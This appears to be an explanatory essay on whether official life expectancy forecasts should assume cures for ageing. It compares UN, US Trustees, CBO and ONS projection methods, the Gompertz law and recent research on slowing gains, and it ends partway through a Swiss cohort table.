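# Should life expectancy forecasts assume cures for ageing?

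## Life expectancy forecasts and what a cure for ageing would mean

Life expectancy is the average length of life in a population. Statistical offices and actuaries forecast it decades ahead, largely by extending past trends. Death rates have fallen slowly for a long time, so forecasters assume they will keep falling slowly. Some scientists, futurists and leaders of AI companies expect treatments that slow or even reverse ageing to arrive within a few decades. If they are right, these forecasts are too low, perhaps by a lot. The question is whether forecasters should allow for such treatments now, before anyone has shown that they work in people.

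A good deal of money depends on whether forecasts assume cures for ageing. *Calibrating tomorrow* (UK Government Actuary's Department, 2026) puts the present value of the British state's pension promises to public-service workers at about £1.3 trillion. A small change in the assumed mortality improvement rate, the yearly percentage fall in the death rate at a given age, can shift that sum by billions. The same assumption affects the timetable for raising the State Pension age and plans for health and social care. *Declining improvement in life expectancy over the generations*, from the French demographic institute INED, lists saving and retirement among the personal decisions that depend on expected lifespan. People who live twenty years longer than they planned for can run out of money, while a government that raises the pension age in expectation of a cure that never arrives deprives people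 of years of pension unnecessarily.

### How a life table works

Every life expectancy figure comes out of a life table. The statistician starts with 100,000 imaginary newborns and applies to them, one year of age at a time, the risks of death that a real population faced. These rows come from Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera (2026), in *United States Life Tables, 2024*:

| Age | Chance of dying within a year | Still alive, of 100,000 born | Average years left |
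|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55% | 100,000 | 79.0 |
| 20 | 0.07% | 98,950 | 59.7 |
| 40 | 0.22% | 96,428 | 41.0 |
| 60 | 0.88% | 88,595 | 23.6 |
| 70 | 1.81% | 78,082 | 16.0 |
| 80 | 4.62% | 58,997 | 9.4 |
| 90 | 13.80% | 25,811 | 4.6 |
| 100 | | 2,116 | 2.2 |

The rest of the table is calculated from the chances of dying at each age. Of the 88,595 people who reach 60, 0.88% (778 people) die before 61, which leaves 87,817 to face the slightly higher risk at 61, and so on for each later age. Together, the original 100,000 people live 7,897,103 years, an average of 79.0 years each, which is the life expectancy at birth.

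A 60-year-old American lives another 23.6 years on average, to 83.6. Life expectancy at birth would also be 83.6 if nobody died before 60, so preventing all those earlier deaths would add less than five years to the American figure. Any large future gain therefore has to come from people living longer after 60, when ageing causes most of its deaths.

### Where life expectancy stands now

The newest official figures are these:

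| | Year | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 2024 | | | 73.3 |
| United States | 2024 | 81.4 | 76.5 | 79.0 |
| United Kingdom | 2022–2024 | 83.0 | 79.1 | |
| Japan | 2025 | 87.33 | 81.35 | |

The world figure, from the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), is 8.4 years higher than in 1995. The British figure, from the Office for National Statistics (ONS) *National life tables* (2025), has barely changed in ten years. The Japanese figure is from the health ministry's (厚生労働省) abridged life tables for 2025, *令和７(2025)年簡易生命表の概況*. The American figure will probably rise again soon. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports a provisional age-adjusted death rate for 2025 that is 4.6% below the 2024 rate and the lowest on record.

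### Period and cohort life expectancy

These figures are all for period life expectancy, which is the average length of life if people faced one year's death rates at every age. A girl born in London in 2024 will, if she lives to 80, face the death rates of 2104, which are not yet known. Cohort life expectancy is the average length of life of people born in one year, counting these later changes in death rates.

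For the UK in 2024, ONS's *Past and projected period and cohort life tables* (2026) put period life expectancy at birth at 83.3 years for women and 79.4 for men. Cohort life expectancy is about seven years higher, at 90.2 and 86.9. In ONS's example, a woman aged 26 in 2026 would live another 58.0 years on average if death rates stayed at their 2026 levels, which is the period measure. The cohort measure uses the projected death rate for age 27 in 2027, age 28 in 2028 and so on, which raises the figure to 62.6 years.

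Those extra years come entirely from forecasts. A period figure for 2024 requires no view about the future, so a cure for ageing in 2050 would not change it. The same cure would greatly raise the cohort figure for children born in 2024, who would be 26 at the time. The effect on a cohort figure depends on how much of the cohort's life still lies ahead. In INED's example, people born in 1940 had lived 85 years by 2025 and needed at most 20 more years of projection, while those born in 2000 needed 80. Future medicine therefore matters much less to a pension scheme whose members are already retired than to one for people in their twenties.

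### The Gompertz law

Between 60 and 90 the American risk of death rises about sixteenfold. That is four doublings in thirty years, or one every seven and a half years. The British actuary Benjamin Gompertz described this pattern in 1825, and it now has the name Gompertz law: adult death rates rise exponentially with age. As a formula,

death rate = a · exp(b · age)

Here *a* sets the overall level of risk and *b* sets how steeply the risk climbs. The risk doubles every ln 2 / *b* years, or about 0.69 / *b*. If *b* is 0.1, it doubles about every seven years. The 2024 American table implies a *b* of roughly 0.09, and *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* puts it at 0.085 for American men in 2010–2019. At either value, the risk doubles about every eight years.

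The law has known limits. It fits badly before about 40, when accidents, violence and other causes that have little to do with ageing make up much of the risk. Some demographers account for these causes by adding a constant, c, so that death rate = c + a · exp(b · age). *Male mortality rates mirror mortality rates of older females* sets out this version. The rise in death rates also seems to slow after about 80. Researchers dispute how much of this slowdown is real, and one paper argues, as its title states, that *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors*. In *Deciphering death*, a commentary on Gompertz's original paper, Kirkwood (2015) writes that researchers no longer treat the formula as a basic law of nature, because death rates follow different curves in some species and among the very old. The formula is still a good summary for people between 40 and 90, though,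 and most deaths in rich countries fall in that range or a little above it.

The formula also explains why major medical advances add so few years to life expectancy. Suppose a new drug halves the death rate at every adult age. A 70-year-old would then have the risk that a 62- or 63-year-old had before, and the risk would keep doubling with age at the same rate. Life expectancy would rise by only about one doubling time, or some seven years.

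### Average and maximum lifespan

Life expectancy is an average, so it can rise a long way without anyone breaking the record for the longest life. Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died on 4 August 1997 aged 122 years and 164 days, holds that record. Guinness World Records' *Oldest person ever* lists her as the only person to have reached 120. Life expectancy for Japanese women rose from 82.85 years in 1995 to 87.33 years in 2025, but nobody surpassed Calment's age during that period.

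Zak (2019), in *Evidence That Jeanne Calment Died in 1934—Not 1997*, disputes the record, arguing that Calment's daughter, Yvonne, took over her mother's identity to avoid financial trouble. *Centenarian clocks*, a paper on checking extreme ages from blood samples, still treats 122 as the maximum human age and describes the documents as verified, though it acknowledges that the controversy continues. Analysing a stored sample of Calment's blood might help settle the dispute, but the consent she signed has so far ruled this out.

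The life table shows why such ages are so rare. An American aged 99 has a 31% chance of dying within the year. Even if the risk stopped rising at that age, only about one centenarian in 3,600 would live to 122. Preventing deaths at 50 or 70 barely changes these odds. A treatment would have to lower the risk of death at very old ages to change them, and people often say "cure" without making clear which of the two they mean.

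### Four things people call a cure

People use "cure for ageing" to mean at least four different results. The table below applies each to a 60-year-old American at 2024 death rates, using effect sizes invented for illustration. No treatment has achieved any of the last three results in people.

| Treatment at age 60 | Yearly risk of death at 60 | Yearly risk at 90 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88% | 13.8% |
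| Cure for one disease that causes a quarter of deaths at every age | 0.66% | 10.4% |
| Slower ageing: risk doubles every 10 years | 0.88% | 7.0% |
| Partial reversal: back to the risk of a 50-year-old, then normal ageing | 0.39% | 4.6% |
| Cure for ageing: risk stops rising | 0.88% | 0.88% |

Curing one disease removes one cause of death, but deaths from the others still become more likely with age. According to Japanese life tables, eliminating cancer would add 2.66 years to life expectancy at birth for women and 3.07 for men. Eliminating cancer, heart disease and stroke together would add 4.77 and 5.84 years. At current rates, these three causes will eventually kill 45% of Japanese men, and the gain from eliminating them is about what the Gompertz law predicts. The death rate among Japanese men doubles roughly every six and a half years of age, so halving it at every age would add about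 six and a half years, and removing 45% of deaths would add a little less. Japanese doctors also record "old age" as a cause of death for more than a fifth of women. Eliminating it would add only 1.25 years for women, because people given this diagnosis die very late, and something else would soon have killed them. Removing the diagnosis from the tables therefore has little to do with curing ageing.

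**Slowing ageing** means that the risk of death still rises with age but takes longer to double, so *b* in the formula is smaller. The benefit starts small and builds up, so such a treatment could be working well but hardly show in national death rates for a decade.

**Reversing part of ageing** means giving an older person a younger person's risk of death. The risk then climbs from that lower level at the same pace as before. A single reversal by ten years would look much like eliminating several diseases at once, but doctors might be able to repeat it. People who speak of longevity escape velocity, the point at which remaining life expectancy grows by at least one year per year, have such repeated reversals in mind.

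**Ending the rise of risk with age** is the only one of the four that can properly be called a "cure for ageing". People would still die of accidents and infections, and they would keep whatever risk of disease they had when treatment began. But someone treated by age 60 would be no more likely to die at 90 than at 60.

Much of the laboratory work on slowing or reversing ageing deals with what goes wrong inside cells. One target is senescent cells, which have stopped dividing, often after damage, but do not die. This is useful because a damaged cell that keeps dividing can turn into a cancer. But senescent cells also release inflammatory signals that harm the tissue around them, and they build up with age. Drugs meant to kill senescent cells are called senolytics.

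A skin cell and a nerve cell carry the same genes, but chemical marks on the DNA and its packaging determine which are active. These marks change with age. In 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka found that switching on four genes could turn an adult mouse cell back into something very like an embryonic stem cell. This full reprogramming is useless as a treatment inside the body, because the cell loses its original type and may form a tumour. Partial reprogramming means switching such genes on only briefly, in the hope of returning cells to a younger state without erasing their type.

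Of the four results, curing single diseases would continue the past trend, which consists largely of progress against particular causes of death. *Calibrating tomorrow* describes Britain's gains over the twentieth century as a series of waves: first fewer infant deaths and infections, later less smoking and safer roads, then from the 1990s much better prevention and treatment of heart disease. None of this required ageing to slow down, and Japanese survival figures suggest that it did not. Between 1955 and 2025, the average yearly death rate of Japanese women aged 65 to 75 fell from about 3.9% to 0.7%, while for those aged 90 to 95 it fell from about 31% to 13%. The older group's rate therefore went from eight times the younger group's to almost nineteen times, though the exact ratio is uncertain because the 1955 figures for the very old rest on few survivors. The risk of death fell at every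 age but, if anything, climbed more steeply with age than before.

Slowing, reversing or ending ageing would each be a break from the trend, because each would change the curve in a way that seventy years of medical progress in Japan did not. An extrapolated trend already includes a steady supply of new treatments for heart disease, cancer and other diseases, so a forecaster who adds a cure for one disease risks counting the same progress twice. The trend does not include a treatment that flattens the curve.

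## What official projections assume about future medicine

Official forecasters rarely state what they expect medicine to achieve. They assume how fast death rates will fall, and that single assumption covers the effects of all future drugs, operations and screening programmes, as well as changes in smoking, diet and income. The Lee–Carter method and the UN's model derive the rate of decline mainly from past data. The US Social Security Trustees and the UK's Office for National Statistics also study past data, but set the long-run rate by judgement.

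### Lee–Carter: continuing the past trend at every age

Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter published the best-known method of extrapolation in 1992. Its formula is

ln m(x,t) = a(x) + b(x) · k(t)

Here m(x,t) is the death rate at age x in year t, and ln is the natural logarithm. a(x) is the average log death rate at age x over the years of data, so it gives the usual shape of the mortality curve. The index k(t) is one number per year that tracks the overall level of mortality, and it falls as people live longer. b(x), which is unrelated to the *b* of the Gompertz law, measures how strongly the death rate at age x responds when k changes.

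The forecaster works through four steps:

1. Choose a period, collect the death rates for every age and year in it, and average their logarithms to get a(x).
2. Find the values of b(x) and k(t) that best reproduce the remaining variation. By convention the b values add up to 1 and the k values to 0, because otherwise many combinations would fit equally well.
3. Continue k as a random walk with drift. Each year's k is the previous year's k, plus a constant, plus a random error. The constant is the total change in k over the period divided by the number of years it took.
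4. Put the projected k back into the formula and build a life table for each future year.

Suppose that k falls by an average of 1 a year and b is 0.012 at age 70 (both numbers are invented). The log death rate at 70 then falls by 0.012 a year, a mortality improvement rate of about 1.2%. Americans aged 70 faced a 1.81% risk of dying in 2024. After 25 years of this improvement, the risk at 70 would be 1.34%, and it would keep falling at the same rate for as long as the forecast ran.

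Apart from the random errors, then, progress continues at a constant rate. The errors give a range around the central projection that widens with time, but its width depends on how much k varied in the past. The b values also stay fixed, so every simulated future repeats the chosen period's pattern of faster improvement at some ages than at others. Death rates have generally fallen more slowly among the very old than among the middle-aged. A Lee–Carter projection therefore makes the mortality curve steeper over time, however far k falls, whereas a treatment that slowed ageing would make it flatter.

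The forecaster's main decision is which years of past data to use. According to the Social Security Administration's *The Long-Range Demographic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026), Lee and Carter long suggested starting in 1900, but in 2015 they suggested 1950, which gives somewhat faster improvement after age 65.

### The UN model: gains that depend on the level already reached

The UN forecasts for every country, including some where infections still kill many children and others where most people die after 80. Its demographers work with life expectancy itself, starting with women's:

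next year's life expectancy = this year's + expected gain + random error

The expected gain in life expectancy depends on how high a country's life expectancy already is. The gain is small at first, while better hygiene and nutrition spread, and grows as vaccines, clean water and basic medical care save children. It shrinks again once most deaths come late in life, because preventing a death at 85 adds only a few years of life, compared with perhaps eighty for a baby.

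A curve with six parameters describes this rise and fall. Four of them fix the levels of life expectancy at which gains speed up and slow down, and the other two set the size of the gains, including the long-run gain. The demographers fit a curve for each country to data from 1950 to 2023, leaving out the pandemic years 2020 and 2021. The model is Bayesian and hierarchical, so each country's curve draws partly on its own history and partly on that of all the others. They then simulate 10,000 futures per country and publish the average. For men, they project the gap between the sexes and subtract it from women's life expectancy. The gap narrows until women's reaches 86 and then stays roughly constant.

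For rich countries, the most important parameter is the long-run gain in life expectancy, which the United Nations does not estimate by curve-fitting alone. It caps the gain at 0.1326 years per calendar year, so that the typical value is about 0.125, or one year every eight years. This figure is based on the ages at death of the longest-lived women in countries such as Sweden and Norway, which have risen by about 1.25 years per decade since around 1970. The reasoning is that average lifespan cannot rise faster than maximum lifespan forever.

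That rule is sensible for a world without ageing treatments, because the ceiling comes from decades in which nobody had one. An effective treatment would raise the maximum as well as the average. The ceiling applies to all 10,000 simulated futures. Fifty years at the ceiling would add 6.6 years to life expectancy, and a simulated country could gain much more in the long run only through a lucky series of random errors. The UN's published prediction intervals therefore don't measure the chance of a breakthrough.

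The 2024 edition is still the newest. The UN Population Division was presenting it as the current one in October 2026.

### The US Trustees: a rate for each age and cause of death

The Social Security Trustees oversee the funds that pay American state pensions and disability benefits, and they publish a 75-year forecast of the funds' finances every year. Their actuaries distrust simple extrapolation. They argue that it makes sense only if future conditions will on average resemble past ones, and that human mortality, unlike labour productivity, has biological limits. They build the forecast from individual causes of death:

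1. They sort deaths into five age groups and six causes: cardiovascular disease, cancer, respiratory disease, dementia, violence and accidents, and everything else.
2. For each combination they measure the trend from 2009 to 2024, without the pandemic years 2020–2023.
3. They choose a long-run yearly fall for each combination. They consult medical researchers on this and use an expert study from Johns Hopkins University as a check.
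4. They move quickly from the recent trend towards the long-run rate, which applies from 2050, and add the causes together.

For people aged 85 and over, the Trustees assume that death rates will fall in the long run by 1.5% a year for cardiovascular disease, 0.5% for cancer and 0.2% for respiratory disease. They also assume modest progress against dementia, although recorded death rates from it rose by about 7% a year between 1979 and 2024 and the researchers the actuaries consulted were pessimistic about a treatment breakthrough.

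Adding up causes in this way tends to make projected progress slow down. If two diseases each cause half of all deaths, and deaths from one fall by 2% a year while deaths from the other do not fall at all, the total falls by 1% a year at first. After fifty years the first disease causes only 27% of deaths, and the total is falling by about 0.5% a year. Extrapolating the total alone would have kept the decline at 1% a year. Which forecast is more accurate depends on whether researchers turn to the neglected disease once the first is under control. The Trustees expect some of this, but not enough to maintain the past rate of decline.

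The Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) has three scenarios. Their names refer to the cost of paying pensions, so "low-cost" is the one in which people die soonest. The first three columns of figures give the average yearly fall in death rates from 2025 to 2100, and the last gives the total fall these rates imply at 65 and over:

| Scenario | All ages | Under 15 | 65 and over | Total fall by 2100, 65 and over |
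|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cost | 0.25% | 0.50% | 0.26% | 18% |
| Intermediate | 0.73% | 1.49% | 0.69% | 40% |
| High-cost | 1.28% | 2.89% | 1.15% | 58% |

The Gompertz law lets us express the last column in years of age. If the risk of death doubles every eight years of age, a 40% fall gives an older person the risk that someone about six years younger faces today. The fall in the high-cost scenario, the Trustees' most favourable for survival, is equivalent to being about ten years younger. A treatment that made a 70-year-old biologically 60 would therefore reduce risk as much in one step as that scenario does in 75 years.

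Unusually for an official body, the Trustees have a written position on such treatments. Their actuaries at the Social Security Administration note that, according to biologists, extending the maximum lifespan would require a fundamental change to the ageing process. They accept that scientists might achieve this one day, but see "no clear evidence" that it will happen within the 75-year forecast period. They also expect physical and mental limits beyond about age 110 to keep slowing progress.

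The lack of clear evidence that ageing treatments will arrive by 2100 is a fair reason to leave them out of a central projection, but it is much less useful for judging how likely they are. It is compatible with a chance of 2% or of 30%, and the Trustees do not give a figure.

The actuaries also point out that the record age of 122 shows no sign of rising much. This can be consistent with the UN's steady increase in maximum lifespan, because the oldest woman to die in Sweden each year can keep getting older for decades without coming near the world record. The more people reach 100, the older the oldest of them will tend to be, even if nobody is ageing more slowly. So the Swedish and Norwegian figures are weak evidence that ageing itself has changed, though they may still be a reasonable guide to the near future.

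Independent technical panels reviewed the Trustees' assumptions in 1999, 2003, 2007, 2011, 2015 and 2019, and each time recommended a faster long-run fall in death rates for people over 65 than the Trustees were using. The recommendations ranged from 0.86% to 1.26% a year, against 0.63% in the 2026 assumptions for 2050–2100. The panels and the Trustees had much the same American data but disagreed about how much ordinary medicine would achieve, and none of these rates implies a cure for ageing.

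### The British approach: from current rates to a chosen rate

British forecasters start with how fast death rates are falling now and move gradually to a rate they think reasonable for the long run. ONS uses deaths from 1975 to 2024 and separates the effects of age, calendar year and year of birth on the improvement. Year of birth matters because some British generations have had much faster improvement than others. The current rate of improvement at each age then moves towards the long-term rate, covering half the distance by the ninth year and all of it by 2049.

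That long-term rate is 1.1% a year for everyone up to age 90, then falls steadily to zero at 110. ONS had used 1.2% since 2010 and cut it to 1.1% in the projections based on 2022 data. *Calibrating tomorrow* attributes the cut to slower progress in recent years and doubt about the long term. In November 2025 ONS asked a panel of demographic experts whether to change the rate again and found no strong case for doing so.

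ONS also publishes a low and a high variant. The newest ONS life tables show what they do to cohort life expectancy for children born in 2024:

| Projection | Long-term yearly fall in death rates | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low variant | 0.5% | 87.1 | 83.5 |
| Central projection | 1.1% | 90.2 | 86.9 |
| High variant | 1.9% | 94.0 | 91.2 |

The ONS high variant used to be 1.5%. In March 2026 the Government Actuary's Department, which advises the British state on pension costs, warned in *Calibrating tomorrow* that the real range of possible life expectancies was "likely to be much wider" than the range between the 0.5% and 1.5% variants. The following month, ONS raised the high variant to 1.9% on its expert panel's advice. ONS says the new variants are still not upper and lower limits.

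The change widens the range, but the projections still assume gradual progress. In the high variant, death rates fall by the same percentage at every age up to 90 and by less above that, so the curve of death rates by age moves down without getting any flatter. At 110 the rate of improvement is still zero. The Government Actuary's Department's *2022-based population projections* lists one other variant that changes only mortality, in which long-term improvement stops, and no variant includes a sudden jump in life expectancy.

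The department mentions people who expect a cure for ageing, including those who say that the first person to live to 1,000 may already be alive. It describes such ideas as highly uncertain and contested, and wants decisions to rest on observable evidence. Its own examples of promising medicine are obesity drugs, Alzheimer's treatments, more precise cancer treatment and AI-assisted diagnosis, all of which treat particular diseases or detect them sooner.

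Private pension schemes and insurers mostly use a different model, from the actuaries' research body, the Continuous Mortality Investigation (CMI). This model also moves from recent improvement rates to a long-term rate, but the CMI supplies only the recent rates, and each user has to choose the long-term one. The CMI illustrates its results with 1.5% because many users choose it, but does not recommend a rate. Users may choose a higher rate than ONS's 1.1% partly because scheme members tend to come from better-off areas, where death rates after 65 have fallen faster.

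Someone who believes in ageing treatments can therefore adapt the CMI model more easily than the other three, by entering a higher number. New data affect the results much less. The Continuous Mortality Investigation's *CMI Model shows further rise in cohort life expectancy* (2026) announced the current version, CMI_2025, in March. Deaths in 2025 were unusually low, and adding them to the model raised life expectancy at 65 by about eight weeks for men and six for women.

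### Projected life expectancy around 2050

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget estimates for the US Congress, assumes that after 2028 the death rate in each five-year age group will keep falling at that group's average pace from 1950 to 2019. CBO's *Demographic Outlook* (2026) describes the agency's projections of births, deaths and migration as highly uncertain.

The table gives period life expectancy at birth. The figures for the three American bodies come from the Social Security Administration, and the world figure comes from the United Nations.

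| Forecaster | Population | Latest figure (2024) | Projection | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN | World | 73.3 | 77.4 in 2054 | 0.14 |
| Social Security Trustees | United States | 79.0 | 81.7 in 2056 | 0.08 |
| CBO | United States | 79.0 | 82.3 in 2056 | 0.10 |
| Census Bureau | United States | 79.0 | 83.8 in 2056 | 0.15 |
| ONS | UK women | 83.3 | 85.95 in 2049 | 0.11 |
| ONS | UK men | 79.4 | 82.40 in 2049 | 0.12 |

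The last column is approximate because the American bodies do not all start from the same estimate of current death rates. The world figure is not really comparable with the others, since much of its growth comes from poorer countries where many early deaths can still be prevented.

The three American projections for 2056 differ by 2.1 years, nearly as much as the whole gain the Trustees expect. But that difference is small compared with what a cure for ageing would add. In all three, American life expectancy rises by one to two months per calendar year.

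These forecasts assume medical progress. The ONS expects British life expectancy to rise by 5.0 years for women and 5.6 years for men between 2024 and 2074. That is about as much as Japan would gain from eliminating cancer, heart disease and stroke. Japan's death rates differ from Britain's, so the comparison is only a rough guide to scale. The central projection also has a third of girls born in 2074 living to 100.

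### The breakthroughs already in the trend

The main argument against adding future cures to a forecast is the risk of double counting. A long-run trend in death rates is the combined result of many inventions that nobody could have listed in advance. Extrapolating it means assuming that more such inventions will come at about the old pace, whatever they turn out to be. If a forecaster then adds a cure for one disease, that cure may already be part of the assumed progress.

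American history partly supports this. The Social Security Administration has calculated how fast death rates fell among people aged 65 and over in seven successive periods. A minus sign means death rates rose.

| Period | Men, yearly fall | Women, yearly fall | Advances that the actuaries mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–1936 | 0.11% | 0.27% | |
| 1936–1954 | 1.44% | 2.00% | Antibiotics, higher living standards |
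| 1954–1968 | −0.64% | 0.46% | |
| 1968–1982 | 1.58% | 2.13% | New treatments, public health insurance for the old and poor |
| 1982–1999 | 0.51% | −0.02% | |
| 1999–2009 | 2.08% | 1.50% | Better drugs and surgery, especially for heart disease and cancer |
| 2009–2024 | 0.67% | 0.49% | |
| **1900–2024** | **0.67%** | **0.84%** | |

About four-fifths of the total proportional fall in these death rates happened during three fast periods, which together lasted 42 of the 124 years. The long-run average therefore comes largely from breakthroughs, and anyone who projects 0.7% or 0.8% a year for the rest of the century is in effect predicting more of them.

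The same table also shows a weakness in the argument. Death rates for older men fell by only 0.11% a year from 1900 to 1936, so a forecaster extrapolating that trend in 1936 would have expected almost no progress. Over the next 18 years, the rates fell by 1.44% a year. Antibiotics are part of the trend only in retrospect, because they were a break from the trend a forecaster could see in 1936.

A short window can mislead in the other direction too. Extrapolating from 1968–1982 would have projected a fall of 2.13% a year in older women's death rates, but the rates then did not fall at all for 17 years. The starting date can also change which sex appears to be improving faster. Among Americans aged 65 to 84, women's death rates have fallen faster than men's since 1900 (0.99% a year against 0.78%), but since 1979 men's have fallen faster (1.27% against 0.75%).

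The claim that "the trend already includes breakthroughs" is true only of breakthroughs similar in size and frequency to those in the chosen years. A long period is safer, but even 124 years contain just three bursts of progress, a very small sample. If older men had made no progress between 1999 and 2009, their average improvement since 1900 would be 0.50% a year instead of 0.67%. Official forecasters cannot solve this problem with better statistics, because they cannot increase the number of past medical revolutions.

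It may also be too optimistic to assume that the old pace will continue. The Trustees' actuaries argue that clean water, antibiotics, vaccines and wider access to doctors brought gains that a country largely makes only once. American health spending rose from 5% of the economy in 1960 to 18% in 2024, and it cannot keep rising at that rate. If past breakthroughs needed ever more money, a forecaster who continues the trend has to assume that future ones will be cheaper.

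This objection has force, but someone could have said much the same in the 1960s, after antibiotics had spread and men's death rates had begun to rise. The next burst of improvement started in 1968. The choice between judgement and extrapolation has not always made much difference to Social Security's projected finances. In 2016 Lee projected American death rates from the trend of 1950–2011 and got about the same 75-year balance for Social Security as the Trustees' cause-by-cause assumptions produced.

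### How large an advance would have to be to break the trend

A new treatment could continue the past trend in death rates or break from it, depending on how quickly people got it. Suppose a treatment halved death rates at every adult age. If it took 50 years to reach everybody, death rates would fall by 1.4% a year, which is within the range of past experience. If it took 25 years, they would fall by 2.7% a year, faster than in any of the seven American periods and much faster than in ONS's high variant.

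The size and speed of a treatment's effect on death rates matter more to a forecast than whether it is classed as an ageing drug. If the first ageing drug lowered older people's risk of death modestly, by 10% over twenty years, its effect on the statistics would be much like that of another good heart drug. It might even sustain the fall in death rates once progress against heart disease runs out. A forecaster who already assumes that death rates will fall by 1.1% a year should add nothing for such a drug unless there is reason to think that other progress will continue without slowing.

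However, official projections do not assume a large effect on ageing itself, which would change the mortality curve in the opposite direction to the one they project. Under the Trustees' intermediate assumptions, death rates fall by about half between 2024 and 2100 for men aged 50 to 64, but by only 37% for men aged 85 and over. The death rate of the very old therefore rises relative to that of the middle-aged.

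Someone cured of ageing at 60 would have a 0.88% yearly risk of death at 90, compared with 13.8% for 90-year-old Americans today. Ordinary progress would take about 250 years to bring the risk at 90 down that far at ONS's long-term rate, more than 140 years at the high variant's rate, and more than 400 at the rates the Trustees assume for people over 85.

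## What death records since 1990 show

A treatment that slowed or reversed ageing in many people would eventually change national death rates. Nobody thinks this has happened yet. But some demographers expected ordinary medicine to keep raising life expectancy as fast in this century as in the last, and the records since 1990 are the best test of this. Life expectancy in rich countries has kept rising, but more slowly, and researchers disagree about whether ageing itself is why it slowed.

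### The slowdown in long-lived populations

In October 2024 the demographer S. Jay Olshansky and three colleagues published *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* in the journal Nature Aging. They define radical life extension as life expectancy rising by at least 0.3 years per calendar year, roughly the pace in rich countries during the twentieth century. They looked for it between 1990 and 2019 in ten populations. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* lists these as the eight countries with the longest-lived people (Japan, South Korea, Australia, France, Italy, Switzerland, Sweden and Spain), plus Hong Kong and the United States.

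At 0.3 years per year, life expectancy would have risen by 8.7 years over the period. *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*, from the University of Illinois Chicago, reports an average gain of 6.5 years in the longest-lived populations, which is about 0.22 a year. Gains slowed in most of the ten populations. Peter Attia MD, a physician's newsletter, reports that only Hong Kong in the 1990s and South Korea in the 2010s reached that 0.3-year rate, and that eight of the ten gained less than 0.2 years per year in the 2010s.

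Older people still benefited from medical progress. Death rates at 65 and over in the longest-lived populations fell 30.2% between 1990 and 2019, or about 1.2% a year. But Olshansky and colleagues calculate that another fall of that size over the next three decades would add only 2.5 years to life expectancy at birth. These figures come from their paper, as quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century*.

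The Gompertz law explains why the gain would be so small. Once nearly everyone survives to old age,

yearly gain in life expectancy ≈ yearly fall in death rates / *b*

where *b* is the steepness of the mortality curve. If *b* is 0.1, a fall of 1.2% a year adds about 0.12 years per year. The paper's figure is a little lower, at 0.08, partly because it counts only improvement after 65. To gain 0.3 years per year, a country would need death rates to fall by about 3% a year at every adult age, decade after decade. Older Americans' death rates did not fall that fast in any of the seven periods since 1900.

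Official projections of life expectancy in the US and the UK rise by 0.08 to 0.15 years per year until about mid-century, far slower than the twentieth-century pace and close to what Olshansky's arithmetic gives. The paper is therefore good reason to doubt that the twentieth-century pace will return without cures for ageing, but little reason to cut official projections.

The researchers also calculated how far death rates at all ages would have to fall to raise life expectancy by a year. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article on the longevity news site Lifespan.io, reports 9.5% for men, to go from 82 to 83, and 20.3% for women, to go from 88 to 89. The men's figure is about what the Gompertz law implies for Japan, but the women's looks too high, since the same calculation gives roughly 12%.

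At recent death rates, an average of 5.1% of women and 1.8% of men in the ten populations would live to 100. Hong Kong has the highest figures, at 12.8% of women and 4.4% of men. Olshansky expects the share to stay below 15% of women and 5% of men in most countries (Associated Press, *Don't expect human life expectancy to grow much more, researcher says*).

That ceiling is less certain than the slowdown, because it depends on a judgement about how much further ordinary medicine can extend life. The economist Andrew Scott debated the paper with Olshansky in AFAR's webinar *How Realistic is a 100 year life*. Scott agreed that only a minority will reach 100, but left open whether it would be 5% or 25%. The ONS's central projection is that a third of girls born in 2074 will reach 100.

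Olshansky and colleagues also considered what would happen if radical life extension continued for another 75 years. Japanese women would then live to 110 on average, about one in five would pass 120, and 6% would reach 150. Olshansky told Scientific American that the team hoped readers would find this ridiculous. It is ridiculous if people go on ageing as they do now, but it would be unremarkable after a cure for ageing. If the yearly risk of death stayed at the 0.88% that Americans face at 60, 45% of 60-year-olds would live to 150. The paper therefore concludes that radical life extension is implausible this century only with the condition "unless the process of biological aging can be slowed", as quoted in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024).

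### Fewer child deaths left to prevent

Olshansky's team used period life expectancy. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, studied cohort life expectancy in 23 rich countries. They took the highest national figure for each birth year. Between the 1900 and 1938 cohorts, that record rose by 0.46 years per birth year. If the record had kept rising at that rate, people born in 1980 in the leading country would live to 100 on average.

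Most people born after 1938 were still alive, so the researchers had to forecast when they would die, using six methods that included the Lee–Carter method and the UN's projections. For people born between 1939 and 2000, the forecast gain in life expectancy was between 0.22 and 0.29 years per birth year, 37–52% less than for earlier cohorts. None of these cohorts was forecast to live to 100 on average.

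All six methods rely on past declines in death rates, so they could agree and still all be too pessimistic. To check, the researchers used five of them to forecast the lifespans of the 1919–1938 cohorts, which were already known. Lee–Carter's forecasts were 2.4 years too low on average. An error of that size would explain 79% of the shortfall from a straight line that the method predicts for the next twenty cohorts. The most accurate method was off by 0.4 years, or 13% of its predicted shortfall. The slowdown is therefore probably real, but Lee–Carter may exaggerate it.

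Better evidence comes from the ages at which the gains shrank. Andrade and colleagues broke the figures down for Switzerland, often the record-holder. The table shows how many years of life expectancy each age group contributed per birth year:

| Age | Born 1900–1938 | Born 1939–2000, forecast | Born 1939–2000, if death rates fall twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
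| 5–20 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 20–40 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 40–60 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Over 60 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| **All ages** | **0.52** | **0.20** | **0.32** |

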